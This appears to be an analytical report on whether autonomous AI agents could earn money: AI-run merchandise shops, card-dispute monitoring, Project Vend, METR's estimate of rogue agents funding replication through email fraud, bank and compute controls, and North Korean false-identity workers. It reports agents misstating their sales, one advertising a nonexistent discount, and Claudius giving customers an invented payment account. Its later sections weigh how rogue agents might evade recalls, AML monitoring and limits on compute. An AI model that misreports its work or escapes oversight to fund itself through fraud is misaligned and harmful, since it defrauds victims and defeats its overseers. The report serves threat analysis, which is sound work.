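The four shops took $979 and made a profit of $255. The agents misjudged their own sales. Claude Opus 4 greatly overestimated its orders, while o3 concluded that it had none. Even AI Digest wrote in its summary of the contest that Gemini failed to list a single product, although Gemini had four orders. An agent's report of its earnings can evidently be badly wrong even when the agent doesn't intend to deceive.

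These profits were only recorded in a Printful account, and neither AI Digest nor Gemini describes a payout to a bank. The agents had no money to spend on advertising during the contest. Gemini later considered donating its $22 to a software project, but there is no record that it did. The contest ended too soon to show whether buyers would later dispute their card payments. Claude Opus 4 could have faced such disputes because it had advertised a "mystery discount" that o3 found did not exist.

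In July 2026, a later agent, Claude Fable 5, received the goal of making as much profit as possible from a shop. It used Fourthwall, another merchandise service, and made its first sale within ninety minutes, according to AI Digest's *Each agent* (2026). By autumn it had about fifty products but only around 20 orders and $360 in profit, mostly from people it had corresponded with, according to AI Digest's *Claude Fable 5*. AI Digest doesn't mention an identity check or a payout for this shop.

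The organisers kept the final say over what agents sold. In October 2026 Binksmith ordered another agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash, to withdraw merchandise that mocked an academic by name, and the agent complied within hours.

Claude Fable 5's profit was also small compared with the cost of running it. In the AI Village FAQ, the organisers say computing and infrastructure cost roughly $10,000 a month for more than 15 agents. Split equally, that is at most about $670 a month per agent, although some models cost much more to run than others. The shop made something like $100 a month, so even if Claude Fable 5 had received all of that, it would probably have needed a sponsor to pay most of its bills.

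## Visa's merchant monitoring programme: what card disputes would do to an AI-run shop

The AI Village shops sold through merchandise services, which ran the checkout. An agent that sold directly to customers would need its own contract for card payments, and would be subject to the card networks' limits on disputes. A shop that takes $10,000 a month is too small to breach Visa's limit for individual sellers. But its acquirer has to meet a stricter limit, and can hold back the shop's money or close its account long before Visa would act.

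### From application to closure

Small online shops rarely deal with an acquirer directly. Most sign up with a payment facilitator such as Stripe or PayPal, which brings many small sellers into the card networks under its own agreement with an acquirer. "Processor" here means whichever company holds the shop's contract.

The processor asks for the business's legal name, tax number, bank account and owners' identities. It also asks what the shop sells and how long customers wait for delivery, because a long wait increases the processor's possible loss. A shop that delivers a written report within minutes will hear about a failed delivery almost at once, but one that takes deposits for furniture could collect three months of payments before any customer knows whether the goods will arrive.

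Visa and payment processors continue to assess a shop after its first sale. Verifi's *Introducing VAMP* lists some of the data that Visa monitors, including the ratios of chargebacks and fraud to sales and the pattern of transactions. Processors use similar data to score their own sellers, usually with formulas they keep private. A sudden jump in sales or a new type of product can count against a shop, although either can also be a sign of success. An agent can change its whole product range overnight, which may lead a processor to suspect that someone has taken over the account.

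Card networks charge some types of business more from the start. Mastercard charges sellers in its high-risk categories $1,000 a year for registration, and in 2026 it added a fee of two cents plus 0.1% per transaction in most regions, according to PayPal's *Fall 2026 Release*. For a shop with 200 Mastercard sales worth $10,000 a month, the registration and transaction fees together come to about $97 a month.

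The contract may also include a rolling reserve, in which the processor keeps, say, 10% of each day's sales and releases the money six months later.

When a processor closes a shop's account, it stops accepting new payments and typically holds the remaining balance until most of the dispute period has passed. The shop still has a claim to whatever is left, but it can't spend the money in the meantime.

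### How Visa counts disputes

Visa processed 106 million disputes, its term for chargebacks, in 2025, 35% more than in 2019, according to its April 2026 announcement of new dispute tools. The Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP) took effect on 1 April 2025, but Visa (2024) gave acquirers until the end of September 2025 to prepare before it enforced the programme's limits.

VAMP replaced separate programmes for fraud and disputes. Under the old dispute programme, a seller with persistent problems could have to pay $50 per dispute plus a $25,000 review fee, and could lose the right to accept Visa cards after twelve months, according to PayPal's *Visa Programs*.

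The new programme uses one ratio, which Visa (2025) defines for sales made without the card present, such as online sales:

**VAMP ratio = (fraud reports + disputes) ÷ settled transactions**

Visa counts cases rather than dollars, so a dispute over $5 counts the same as one over $5,000. A fraudulent sale can also count twice, once when the issuer reports the fraud and again when it disputes the payment. Suppose a shop makes 1,000 sales in a month. Four customers complain that nothing arrived, and three others say they never made the purchase. If the issuers report and dispute all three fraud claims, the shop has 4 + (3 × 2) = 10 cases and a ratio of 1%.

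A seller can keep a case out of the ratio by settling it before it becomes a formal dispute, usually with a refund. Winning the dispute does not remove the case from the ratio, according to Redo's *Visa VAMP thresholds for 2026, and what they mean for Shopify merchants* (2026). An honest shop may therefore do better to refund a doubtful complaint than to fight it and win.

The main limits in the United States, Canada, the EU and the Asia-Pacific region are as follows.

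| Who exceeds the limit | Ratio | Minimum cases a month | Charge per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquirer, "above standard" | 0.5% to under 0.7% | 1,500 | $4, since January 2026 |
| Acquirer, "excessive" | 0.7% or more | 1,500 | $8, since October 2025 |
| Seller, "excessive" | 1.5% or more (2.2% until April 2026) | 1,500 | $8, since October 2025 |

The limits come from Visa's fact sheet, which does not mention charges. The charges come from PayPal's *Spring 2026 Release Guide* and an acquirer's help page, *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP)*. The help page adds that there is no charge for the first breach in twelve months. According to TabaPay's *The Next Phase of Visa's VAMP initiative*, Visa bills the acquirer, which may pass the cost on to the sellers responsible. PayPal's autumn update mentions no further change to the limits.

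Once a seller exceeds the limit, it pays for every case that month, not only those above the limit, according to Forter's *Visa's Updated VAMP Program*. A seller with 1,500 cases and a ratio of 1.5% has made 100,000 sales that month and would owe $12,000.

A shop with 200 sales a month cannot reach Visa's seller limit of 1,500 cases, because it would have only 400 even if every sale led to both a fraud report and a dispute. But Visa applies that limit only when the acquirer is within its own limit. PayPal warns that if the acquirer's ratio exceeds 0.5%, sellers with ratios of 0.5% or more will pay the charges too. One dispute in 200 sales is a ratio of 0.5%, so under the rule as PayPal describes it, the shop could owe $4 for a single dispute.

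A shop can survive a $4 charge, but the acquirer's limit gives processors a reason to avoid whole groups of sellers. For example, an acquirer with a million sales a month and 4,500 cases has a ratio of 0.45%. If it takes on 1,000 agent-run shops, each with 200 sales and two fraud claims that count twice, it has 8,500 cases on 1.2 million sales, or 0.71%, and Visa classes it as excessive. No single shop pushed it over the limit, but it could get back under by dropping all 1,000. Shops that run on the same model may well make the same mistakes, which would make such a group riskier than 1,000 unrelated small businesses.

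Visa has a separate limit for *enumeration*, in which criminals test stolen or guessed card numbers by submitting many payments to a shop's checkout. A shop reaches the limit when it receives 300,000 such attempts in a month and they make up at least 20% of its authorisation requests. A new shop with a poorly protected checkout could receive large numbers of these attempts without doing anything dishonest.

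### Mastercard and the list of terminated sellers

Mastercard's equivalent, the Excessive Chargeback Program, starts at 100 chargebacks a month, according to Beancount's *Visa and Mastercard Just Tightened Chargeback Monitoring Again*. Chargebacks must also reach 1.5% of sales. A shop with 200 sales a month would need disputes on half of them to reach the count, so this programme, too, is unlikely to stop a small seller.

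A more lasting danger is MATCH, a list of terminated sellers that Mastercard runs and acquirers share. Acquirers check it before accepting a new seller, and they add sellers they have dropped for reasons such as fraud or excessive chargebacks. An entry normally stays for five years. Many acquirers refuse anyone on the list, though they are allowed to accept them.

MATCH records a business's owners as well as the business, so a listing would also count against the agent's sponsor. The operator could quickly replace the agent with a different model, but the sponsor would still have trouble opening another account to accept cards. A sponsor with several businesses could lose card payments for all of them because of one agent's shop, and so has good reason to supervise it.

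### A dispute step by step

Suppose a customer pays the shop $50 for a report and later complains to the card issuer. For some types of complaint, the issuer must wait 15 days before sending the dispute on, to give the shop time to refund the customer. Visa's *Dispute Resolution* restated this rule during the pandemic. If the shop doesn't refund the customer, the issuer sends the dispute to the acquirer, which takes the $50 from the shop's account if the claim is valid and tells the shop.

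Visa (2016) set out two routes for the next steps, one for claims of fraud or missing authorisation and another for processing errors and complaints about goods. In a fraud case, the acquirer's answer counts as *pre-arbitration*, the two banks' last attempt to settle the matter before Visa rules on it. A complaint about goods goes through an extra round before pre-arbitration.

| Stage | Customer denies making the purchase | Customer complains about the goods |
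|---|---|---|
| Issuer opens the dispute | Within 120 days of the sale | Usually within 120 days of the sale or expected delivery |
| Acquirer answers for the shop | Within 30 days | Within 30 days |
| Issuer starts pre-arbitration | Not needed | Within 30 days |
| Other side replies to pre-arbitration | Within 30 days | Within 30 days |
| Either bank can take the case to Visa | Within 10 days | Within 10 days |
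| Total if everyone uses the full time | 190 days | 220 days |

The 120-day limit is the maximum in most cases, according to Chargebacks911's *Chargeback Rules Knowledge Guide*, and Elavon's *Visa transactions Chargeback reason codes* gives the same later deadlines for fraud claims. The 540-day limit applies only to some delayed deliveries, according to Chargeflow's *Stop BFCM chargebacks before they ship*. The shop may have less time to respond than the table shows, because its acquirer can set an earlier deadline to allow time to prepare the case.

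Since April 2025, Visa has charged US sellers nothing for a dispute they accept within ten days and $7 for one they ignore until it expires, according to Chargebacks911's *Visa Rule Changes*. Processors usually add their own fee. Chargeflow puts the fee for a Visa ruling at $600, so seeking one makes little sense for a $50 sale.

An AI agent should be good at meeting these deadlines, because it can read each notice when it arrives, search the order records and draft an answer in minutes. But Visa is developing a tool that writes sellers' responses with generative AI, so a well-written answer may soon give an AI-run shop little advantage over other shops.

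### Which evidence helps

The shop's chances of winning a dispute depend more on the records it kept at the time of the sale. For a fraud claim over a digital product, Visa's dispute guidelines for merchants call for a description of the product, the date and time of the download, and at least two further details. These can include the buyer's IP address and location, or proof that the same device and card were used for an earlier, undisputed purchase. For physical goods, the shop can show that it delivered to an address the card issuer had matched to the cardholder.

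Visa calls such material *compelling evidence*, but that does not mean the issuer must accept it. The issuer can ask the cardholder to review the evidence and explain why they still dispute the sale.

Since April 2023, sellers have had a stronger option, Compelling Evidence 3.0, for disputing *friendly fraud*, in which real customers deny purchases they made. Visa's *Compelling Evidence 3.0 Merchant Readiness* (2023) requires two earlier purchases from the same shop, each between 120 and 365 days old when the dispute begins and free of fraud claims. These purchases must match the disputed sale on at least two of four details: the customer's user ID, delivery address, internet address and device. At least one match must be the internet address or the device.

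If the evidence qualifies, liability moves back to the issuer, though the issuer can contest this in arbitration. The fraud report also no longer counts towards the VAMP ratio, provided the evidence arrives before Visa extracts the data. The seller can submit the evidence through this route only once. According to *Visa Compelling Evidence 3.0*, Visa has automatically qualified some sales since October 2025 using data from its authentication services, which should reduce the paperwork.

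A new shop can hardly use this rule. If it opened on 1 January, its first sales would not be old enough to count until 1 May, and even then the customer must have bought from it twice before. An agent that sells single reports to strangers may never have such customers.

Authenticating customers at checkout helps a shop from its first day. In Europe, the law requires *strong customer authentication* for most online card payments, which means customers prove their identity with two independent factors, such as a phone and a fingerprint. If the customer passes the check through Visa's service, Visa Secure, Visa protects the shop from fraud disputes and the issuer bears the loss. The shop has the same protection if it attempts the check but the issuer or cardholder does not take part, and none if it never attempts the check. The details vary by region.

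The protection does not cover complaints about the goods, so a customer who passes a fingerprint check can still complain that the report never arrived or was full of errors. Forter adds that disputes still count towards the seller's VAMP ratio when the seller is not liable for them, so a shop can look risky to its processor even if it loses no money on them.

Preventing disputes costs an honest shop less than contesting them with evidence. Much of Visa's advice on prevention would be easy for an agent to follow, such as using a name that customers will recognise on their card statements, showing refund terms before payment, warning buyers about delays and cancelling subscriptions promptly.

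### A shop with $10,000 a month

A hypothetical shop makes 200 sales of $50 each month. Its processor pays out at the end of the month and keeps 10% in reserve for six months. Disputes arrive the month after the sale, and the shop loses all of them. Each dispute costs the shop $70, which is the $50 sale plus a $20 fee. The example leaves out ordinary card fees and the cost of running the shop.

Customers dispute 1% of sales, or two a month, if the shop is honest, and 30%, or 60 a month, if it is deceptive and often does not deliver the reports it sells.

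| Usable revenue | Honest shop | Deceptive shop |
|---|---|---|
| After one month | $9,000 | $9,000 |
| After three months | $26,720 | $18,600 |
| After six months | $53,300 | $33,000 |
| After three months, if the processor closes the account before the third payout | $17,860 | $13,800 |

After six months, the honest shop has made $60,000 in sales. It has received six payouts of $9,000, less $140 a month for five months of disputes, and the processor still holds $6,000 in reserve. Disputes have cost the shop just over 1% of its sales so far, while the reserve holds back 10%, nearly all of which the shop will recover if it stays open.

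Closure has a much larger effect. At the end of month three, the processor holds the third payout of $8,860 and a reserve of $3,000, which together come to $11,860, almost 40% of everything the shop has sold. One more month of disputes will take $140 of that. If the processor releases the rest after six months, the honest shop gets $11,720 back. Until then, it has to pay its bills from the $17,860 it has already received, with no new card sales.

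The deceptive shop has $7,800 on hold at closure, but the last $4,200 of disputes reduces this to $3,600. The processor might keep more under its contract. The six-month figure of $33,000 is unrealistic, because few processors would tolerate disputes on 30% of sales for that long.

In the first month the two shops look identical, because each has taken $10,000 and neither has any disputes yet. If the deceptive shop's sales were all made with stolen cards, that month's sales alone would lead to $14,000 in disputes and fees, after the processor had already paid out $9,000. The processor may therefore delay payouts to any agent with no trading history, including honest ones.

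The payout schedule also affects how much money a processor can withhold when it closes an account. If the processor had paid the honest shop daily with a two-day delay, it would have withheld about $600 of payouts plus the $3,000 reserve. An agent choosing a processor should therefore compare payout delays and reserve terms at least as carefully as fees.

### Project Vend

In Project Vend, in the spring of 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, the firm behind Vending-Bench, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small, real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop had a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers through the office chat, while people from Andon Labs did the physical work.

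Claudius took payments through Venmo, a US payment app that opens accounts for people and registered businesses. Anthropic or Andon Labs presumably held the account, which made one of them the shop's sponsor. Claudius itself caused the clearest payment failure when, for a time, it told customers to send money to a Venmo account it had made up.

This mistake is possible when customers send the money themselves. In an ordinary card checkout, the processor pays the bank account the sponsor registered, and the agent cannot redirect the payment through anything it writes in a chat. But a card checkout would have exposed Claudius to disputes if it promised goods it could not supply.

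Anthropic attributes the losses mainly to poor business decisions. Employees talked Claudius into handing out discount codes, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to under $800.

Almost all the customers were Anthropic employees who knew it was an experiment and could complain in the chat, so they had much less reason to call their banks than strangers who had bought from an unfamiliar website. The project is therefore weak evidence of how many disputes an AI-run shop would face from the public. It does show that an agent with no dishonest aim can give customers false payment details, and a processor reviewing complaints from outside might struggle to distinguish this from fraud.

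## METR's email-fraud estimate: what bank recalls and money-laundering controls would leave

Claudius lost money on honest trade, and an unsupervised agent might turn to crime instead. In November 2024 METR described a threat it calls *rogue replication*, in which AI agents outside anyone's control use their earnings to run more copies of themselves. METR found no decisive barrier to such agents multiplying. One possible source of income was *business email compromise*, in which a criminal tricks a firm into sending money to a fraudulent account. METR estimated that agents that captured 5% of this market would make hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

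Market figures of this kind usually measure what victims lose. The criminals keep less, because banks freeze or return some of the money and accomplices take a share of the rest.

### The case for a large criminal income

A population of rogue agents can grow if the average agent earns more than it costs to run. Honest work might not provide that surplus for long, because companies will run their own agents and competition should push the price of the work down towards the cost of computing power. Fraud should face less of this competition because law-abiding companies don't compete for the proceeds, although human criminals using the same models would.

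Email fraud also involves a lot of reading and writing, which language models do well. In a typical case, a firm that owes money to a supplier receives a message that appears to come from the supplier and gives new bank details. The firm authorises the payment itself, so its bank sees a customer in good standing paying an invoice.

According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), victims filed 24,768 complaints of business email compromise in 2025 and lost $3.05 billion, an average of about $123,000 per complaint. Losses were $2.95 billion in 2023 and $2.77 billion in 2024. Human criminals have therefore sustained this fraud for years against the same banks and police that an agent would face, which is probably the best evidence for METR's view that no barrier is decisive.

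The FBI's figure covers only the losses that victims, mostly in the United States, report to it. Five per cent of $3.05 billion is $152 million, so METR's "hundreds of millions" requires total losses of at least $4 billion. True losses may well be that large. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) cites a Consumer Federation of America estimate that true losses are more than seven times those reported to the FBI. If that multiple held for email fraud, a 5% share would be about $1.07 billion. But the estimate covers all online scams and crimes, and the multiple for email fraud is probably lower, because a firm that has lost $123,000 is probably more likely to report it than a person embarrassed by a smaller loss. METR's figure is a reasonable estimate of what the victims would lose.

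The 5% share is harder to assess. At the average loss, taking 5% of the reported market would require about 1,240 successful frauds a year, or 24 a week. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found AI agents significantly weaker on challenges that required strategic judgment, stealth and modeling adversaries. Stealing from firms while banks and police look for the money takes all three, though models have improved quickly at other skills.

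METR was divided over how large a population of rogue agents could become, and it gave the threat a lower priority than others. Its more recent *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly could start small ones but could not make them highly robust, and it expected robustness to increase substantially in the following months. An agent that can secretly use its developer's computers does not need a bank account, so payment controls would do little against that threat.

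### Recalls and freezes

A firm that discovers a fraudulent transfer can ask its bank to recall the money. In the United States, it can also report the case to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which has had a team for freezing stolen funds since 2018. If a case meets its criteria, the team sends the transaction details to a contact at the recipient's bank and asks the bank to freeze the account. If the money has already moved to a second account, the team can pursue it there too.

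For money sent abroad, the team works with foreign police and with FinCEN, the US Treasury unit that collects reports of suspicious transactions. FinCEN (2026) advises victims to report transfers quickly because it has the best chance of stopping or recovering those reported to the police within 72 hours. FinCEN says its programme for stolen funds sent abroad has stopped more than $1.8 billion since it began.

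The table gives the FBI team's results for 2025. The domestic figures come from the FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process*, and subtracting them from the totals in the annual report gives the amount sent abroad.

| | Within the US | Abroad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 3,574 | 326 | 3,900 |
| Money sent | $833 million | $331 million | $1,164 million |
| Money frozen | $507 million | $172 million | $679 million |
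| Share frozen | 61% | 52% | 58% |

The 58% applies only to cases in which the FBI sought a freeze, where somebody had noticed the fraud and supplied enough detail for the team to act. If criminals lost that share of every theft, email fraud would be much less profitable than the loss figures suggest. The cases were also unusually large, averaging about $298,000, more than twice the average email-fraud complaint.

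The cases also included frauds other than email compromise. The FBI notes that most used to involve email compromise, but that cases of fake technical support and hijacked bank accounts increased in 2025. Only 104 of the 642 cases with victims aged 60 or over involved email compromise.

The share frozen is lower when measured against all reported email-fraud losses. The $679 million the FBI team froze would be only 22% of those losses even if all of it had come from email fraud. Some of it came from other crimes, so the true share is lower, and counting unreported frauds would lower it further. But banks also recall payments without the FBI's help, and the team's figures leave those out. The 22% is therefore a rough guide to what criminals lose, and the real rate could be higher or lower.

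In three of the FBI's cases from 2025, the outcome depended heavily on timing and on who contacted the bank. In one, a Missouri buyer followed false instructions from a "title company" in March and sent over $1.3 million for a property. The bank froze the receiving account and found that other victims had also paid into it. The account's owner was the victim of another scam and had been told to send $1 million on to Hong Kong.

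In April, a month later, a city government in Oregon sent a much larger payment, more than $6 million, to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, which followed a victim's report in March, the receiving bank asked the sending bank to confirm the payment instructions, and the sending bank recalled the transfer.

In August, homebuyers sent over $449,000 after receiving an email that impersonated their attorneys. They told their own bank, and their real attorneys tried several times but could not reach the receiving bank. When the FBI team contacted that bank, the full amount was still in the account and on hold. A faster thief might have moved it during the delay.

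### How a bank monitors its own customers

A recall begins when a victim notices the fraud, but anti-money-laundering (AML) monitoring can begin sooner because the criminal's bank monitors the account's transactions. Suppose a victim pays a false invoice, sending $123,000 to the account of a company that claims to do consulting.

When a company applies for an account, the bank collects the identity details that US law requires and usually asks what the business does and how much money it expects to handle. Monitoring software compares each transaction with these answers, the account's history and patterns the bank associates with crime. If the consulting company had never received more than $5,000, the payment would probably trigger an alert.

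An analyst then reviews the alert. Many alerts have an innocent explanation, and the analyst can dismiss them, perhaps after asking the customer for a contract or an invoice. The bank may delay outgoing payments during the review. If the activity still looks suspicious, the bank must file a *suspicious-activity report* with FinCEN. US rules have long given the bank 30 days to file after it detects the activity, or up to 60 if it cannot identify a suspect.

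Filing a report does not freeze an account. The bank decides separately whether to restrict or close it, and investigators sometimes prefer that it stay open so they can trace the money. The law forbids the bank to tell the customer that it has filed a report.

This secrecy would make it harder for an agent to learn from a bank's response than from a failed program, which usually produces an error message. A customer under suspicion may see only a slow payment, or get a letter weeks later closing the account without giving a reason. In the meantime, the agent's copies could repeat its mistake at other banks.

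Monitoring still misses a lot. The account in the Missouri case had received money from several victims before the FBI asked the bank to freeze it. Across the FBI team's 3,900 cases, about $485 million was not frozen, even though someone had already reported the fraud in each case.

Banks could catch more by lowering the threshold for alerts, but they would then have to investigate many more honest customers. Suppose a bank has a million accounts, 100 of which receive stolen money, and its software flags 80 of those along with 1% of the honest accounts. Analysts then have about 10,080 accounts to review, and fewer than one in a hundred holds stolen money. The bank cannot reasonably freeze them all based on an alert alone, so it takes time to investigate. The software also misses the other 20 criminal accounts.

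False alarms matter for honest agents too. A shop run by an agent might trade at all hours and make many small payments for data and computing power. If a bank's software was trained on transactions from shops run by people, it may repeatedly flag the agent's sponsor, and the bank may eventually decide that the account costs more to monitor than it earns.

### How much of METR's figure survives

The agents' usable revenue from email fraud depends on two deductions:

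**usable revenue = victims' losses × (1 − share frozen or recalled) × (1 − share of the rest paid to others)**

The second deduction covers payments to the accomplices who lend their names to accounts and to anyone else who helps move the money, plus fees for converting it. The table applies three sets of assumptions to a 5% share of the market. The first column of dollar figures uses the losses reported to the FBI, and the second uses losses seven times as high.

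| Assumption | Frozen or recalled | Rest paid to others | Share kept | From $152 million | From $1.07 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak controls | 22% | 10% | 70% | $107 million | $750 million |
| Moderate controls | 40% | 50% | 30% | $46 million | $320 million |
| Strong controls | 80% | 75% | 5% | $8 million | $53 million |

Only the 22% rate is based on data, and the other rates are guesses that cover a wide range. Accomplices might charge an agent more than they charge other criminals because the agent cannot easily punish them for taking all the money.

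If email fraud is limited to the losses reported to the FBI, the agents would make less than hundreds of millions of dollars a year under all three assumptions about controls. They would reach that amount under weak or moderate controls if the larger estimate of the market is correct. METR's dollar figure is therefore possible as an estimate of income only if much email fraud goes unreported and the agents keep a fair part of the proceeds.

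A smaller income could still pay for many agents. The organisers of AI Village spend up to about $8,000 a year per agent, and in the 2026 fundraiser the agents ran for about four hours a day. Running an agent around the clock at the same rate would cost perhaps $48,000 a year, so the lowest figure in the table would pay for around 160 agents, and $107 million would pay for about 2,200. This comparison is crude, because running a stolen model would not cost the same as paying a developer to use one. It does suggest that a group of agents that had already reached 5% of the market could lose 95% of its takings and still cover its costs.

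Reaching that size is the difficult part, because the agents would probably keep a smaller share of their takings as they grew. A group that commits one fraud a month needs few accounts and gives banks little to compare. At 24 frauds a week, the group would need a steady supply of new accounts, and each victim's report would help banks recognise the next payment, as the Missouri report did in the Oregon case. A small group might keep 30% of its takings and a large one only 5%. Bank controls could then limit the agents' growth without stopping them entirely.

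A bank that learned to recognise one copy of a model might recognise many. Human criminals work in many separate groups with different habits and contacts, so although together they already run the entire email-fraud market and banks have not stopped them, a large population of AI agents may not fare as well. METR's conclusion that no barrier is decisive holds up reasonably well for a small population of rogue agents, but the email-fraud estimate gives it much weaker support for a large one.

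### Whether paying for computing power is easier to stop

Money only helps an agent replicate once it is spent, so some critics would put the main control at the sale of computing power. Segerie (2024), in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, called for a treaty to prevent the spread of AI systems that can replicate and worried that the world was approaching a point of no return. In an online debate, one critic replied that it would be hard to stop the crimes but relatively easy to stop agents from paying for computing power.

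Fraud can reach any firm with an email address, but far fewer companies sell access to the most powerful AI chips. A supplier can also switch off a server at once, whereas a bank may have to trace money through several accounts. The critic added that more agents would be easier to detect. Large models add to the agents' difficulty because one copy may not fit on a single machine. By rough calculations in the debate, each copy of a large future model would need eight to twenty servers with eight chips each, or about 64 to 160 chips.

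Others in the debate doubted that governments could cut off the supply. Many powerful chips are already in private hands around the world, and some suppliers check their customers less carefully than others. If a few countries tightened their rules, others might keep theirs loose to attract business. One participant said they had rented three eight-chip servers the week before without any KYC check.

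That report is evidence that a supplier might not ask who its customer is. It doesn't show that an agent could have paid, because a person renting a server usually pays from a bank account or card whose issuer has already checked their identity. If a supplier accepts crypto, customers who pay that way may not have been through those checks.

A recall can also come too late to stop the agent from benefiting, because the agent uses computing power as it buys it. If a bank recalls the payment a week later, the supplier may lose the money, but the agent has already run for a week. To prevent this, the supplier would have to check customers before their first payment, or limit how much new customers can use until the risk of a recall has fallen. Payment processors already take a similar precaution with new shops by delaying their payouts.

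The two sides disagreed less about the scale rogue agents could reach than about whether anyone could shut them all down. One participant thought human-level rogue agents might be difficult to eliminate but did not expect them to obtain even 5% of the world's AI chips. That participant thought the world could keep the agents away from most of the supply, and that the agents' position would worsen as manufacturers and governments handled newer chips more carefully.

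Critics also concluded that rogue agents would be a minor threat compared with AI systems that people deliberately deploy in important institutions. To remain relevant, rogue agents would have to improve as fast as the leading laboratories, with far less computing power and while people tried to shut them down. One participant replied that rogue agents would matter more if governments ever wanted to slow AI development, because a small population that nobody could switch off might keep advancing while the laboratories held back. The participant conceded that a world able to coordinate such a slowdown could probably also restrict the agents' access to chips, but thought this would reduce the risk, not remove it.

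## North Korean remote workers: wages earned under false identities

A firm that falls for email fraud calls its bank when the real supplier asks for the money. An employer paying someone who works under a false identity has no such reason to call, because it gets work in return. Remote work would therefore suit an AI agent well, but no company can lawfully put an agent on its payroll, and the agent has no true identity to give an employer or a bank.

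North Korean technology workers face a similar problem because US sanctions keep American companies from hiring them. They apply for remote jobs under stolen or invented identities. Estimates of their earnings are rough. Fortune (2025) reported up to $600 million a year from US and European companies, and Hyde (2026) cites a US Treasury estimate of nearly $800 million for 2024. These workers can evidently still draw salaries despite the sanctions, but usually with paid help from people who live in the United States.

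### Two prosecutions

Christina Chapman of Arizona kept the workers' company laptops running in her home, an arrangement known as a *laptop farm*, so that employers believed their new staff were in the United States. The IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025) lists a television network, a car maker and an aerospace manufacturer among the companies deceived. Employers paid some of the wages by direct deposit into Chapman's accounts and others by payroll cheque in the stolen names. She then sent money abroad. The workers often found their jobs through staffing agencies, according to the Justice Department's *Arizona Woman Pleads Guilty in Fraud Scheme That Illegally Generated $17 Million*.

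At least five US residents, including Zhenxing Wang of New Jersey, together kept hundreds of company laptops in their homes. Kejia Wang, also of New Jersey, supervised them. The two men also set up shell companies and opened financial accounts for them. Employers paid millions of dollars into these accounts, and much of it went on to partners overseas, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. The employers also lost at least $3 million to legal fees, network repairs and other damage.

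| | Chapman | Wang and Wang |
|---|---|---|
| Period | October 2020 to October 2023 | About 2021 to October 2024 |
| Employers deceived | 309 in the US, 2 abroad | More than 100 |
| Stolen identities | 68 | More than 80 |
| Earnings from the jobs | $17.1 million | More than $5 million |
| Average per employer | About $55,000 | About $50,000 |
| Fees to US accomplices | $176,850 | Nearly $700,000 |
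| Workers' money seized or forfeited | $284,556 | Tens of thousands of dollars |
| Prison sentences | 102 months | 108 and 92 months |

The averages are low for American technology jobs, some of which pay well over $100,000 a year. Many of the jobs may have lasted only a few months. If so, individual employers kept dismissing workers while the schemes carried on for years.

### How little of the money the authorities caught

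In the Chapman case, the forfeited money bound for the workers equaled 1.7% of their earnings. In the Wang case, investigators seized 29 financial accounts in June 2025, but the accounts held less than 2% of what the scheme had earned. Investigators had searched the laptop farms eight months earlier, which gave anyone who still controlled the accounts time to empty them.

The courts took more from the accomplices. Chapman must pay a sum equal to everything she charged the workers, Fortune reports, and the Wangs must forfeit $600,000 in fees. These orders remove the profit from helping, but they do not recover wages that have already left the country.

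Published figures suggest that the workers in the Wang case kept about 84% of their earnings after seizures and accomplices' fees, and that those in the Chapman case kept about 97%. Both percentages are somewhat too high because they leave out the cost of moving money abroad and payments to any helpers whom prosecutors did not identify. Email fraudsters keep much less in the cases that reach the FBI's recovery team, which froze 58% of the money in 2025.

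Much of the difference comes from how employers pay wages. Suppose a worker earns $120,000 a year, paid twice a month, and the employer discovers the false identity after six months. The worker has earned $60,000 by then, and the employer can easily withhold only the last $5,000. It might sue for the rest, but it has received six months of work and does not know whom to sue. By contrast, a card processor could still be holding a tenth of a new shop's takings after six months.

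The largest seizure of wages involved crypto. In June 2025, prosecutors asked a court to give the government permanent ownership of more than $7.74 million, which they allege North Korean workers had earned at blockchain companies and elsewhere, often in stablecoins. The government had frozen the funds as the workers' network tried to launder them. The Justice Department's *Department Files Civil Forfeiture Complaint Against More Than $7.74 Million Laundered* quotes an FBI official who called this one of the bureau's first successful seizures of such workers' money. The amount is about 1% of what the Treasury estimates they earned in 2024 alone.

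A stablecoin wage does not need to pass through an American's bank account. In 2025, the Justice Department also announced the indictment of four North Koreans who allegedly worked as a team from the United Arab Emirates. Three of them got jobs at crypto companies, one in Atlanta and two in Serbia, and the announcement mentions no US resident who helped them. But the $7.74 million case shows that a worker's crypto wages can still be frozen after the employer has paid them. Few employers outside the crypto industry would pay wages in crypto.

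### Which of the five controls mattered

The banks' identity checks did little to block the wages. Chapman was a real customer with a real address, and the Wangs' companies existed on paper, so the banks could correctly identify the account holders without learning who had earned the money. The checks may still have helped later by connecting the wages to people whom investigators could find and arrest.

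The controls on receiving payment were even weaker. A salary from a large company to a US account is a very ordinary bank transfer, and the employer wants it to go through.

Banks and other companies sometimes close the workers' accounts. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026) reports that the workers change bank accounts, street addresses and social media accounts unusually often because of "account bans and other disruptions". The FBI does not separate bank closures from social media bans, so it is unclear how much AML monitoring hinders the workers. AML monitoring did not stop millions of dollars from passing through the Wangs' accounts.

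The stronger controls came before any money moved. The workers in the Chapman case also applied to two US government agencies, and the IRS describes those attempts as "generally unsuccessful". The IRS does not give a reason, but the likely one is that government agencies usually vet new staff more thoroughly than private companies do. The FBI advises companies to confirm the right to work through the government's system and to verify applicants live, but claims only that such steps "raise friction". The Chapman conspirators sent false information to the Department of Homeland Security more than 100 times, and their scheme still ran for three years.

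The FBI warns that aggressive checks carry an unusually high risk of flagging legitimate employees and rejecting qualified applicants, and that blocking names can harm the people whose identities North Korean workers stole.

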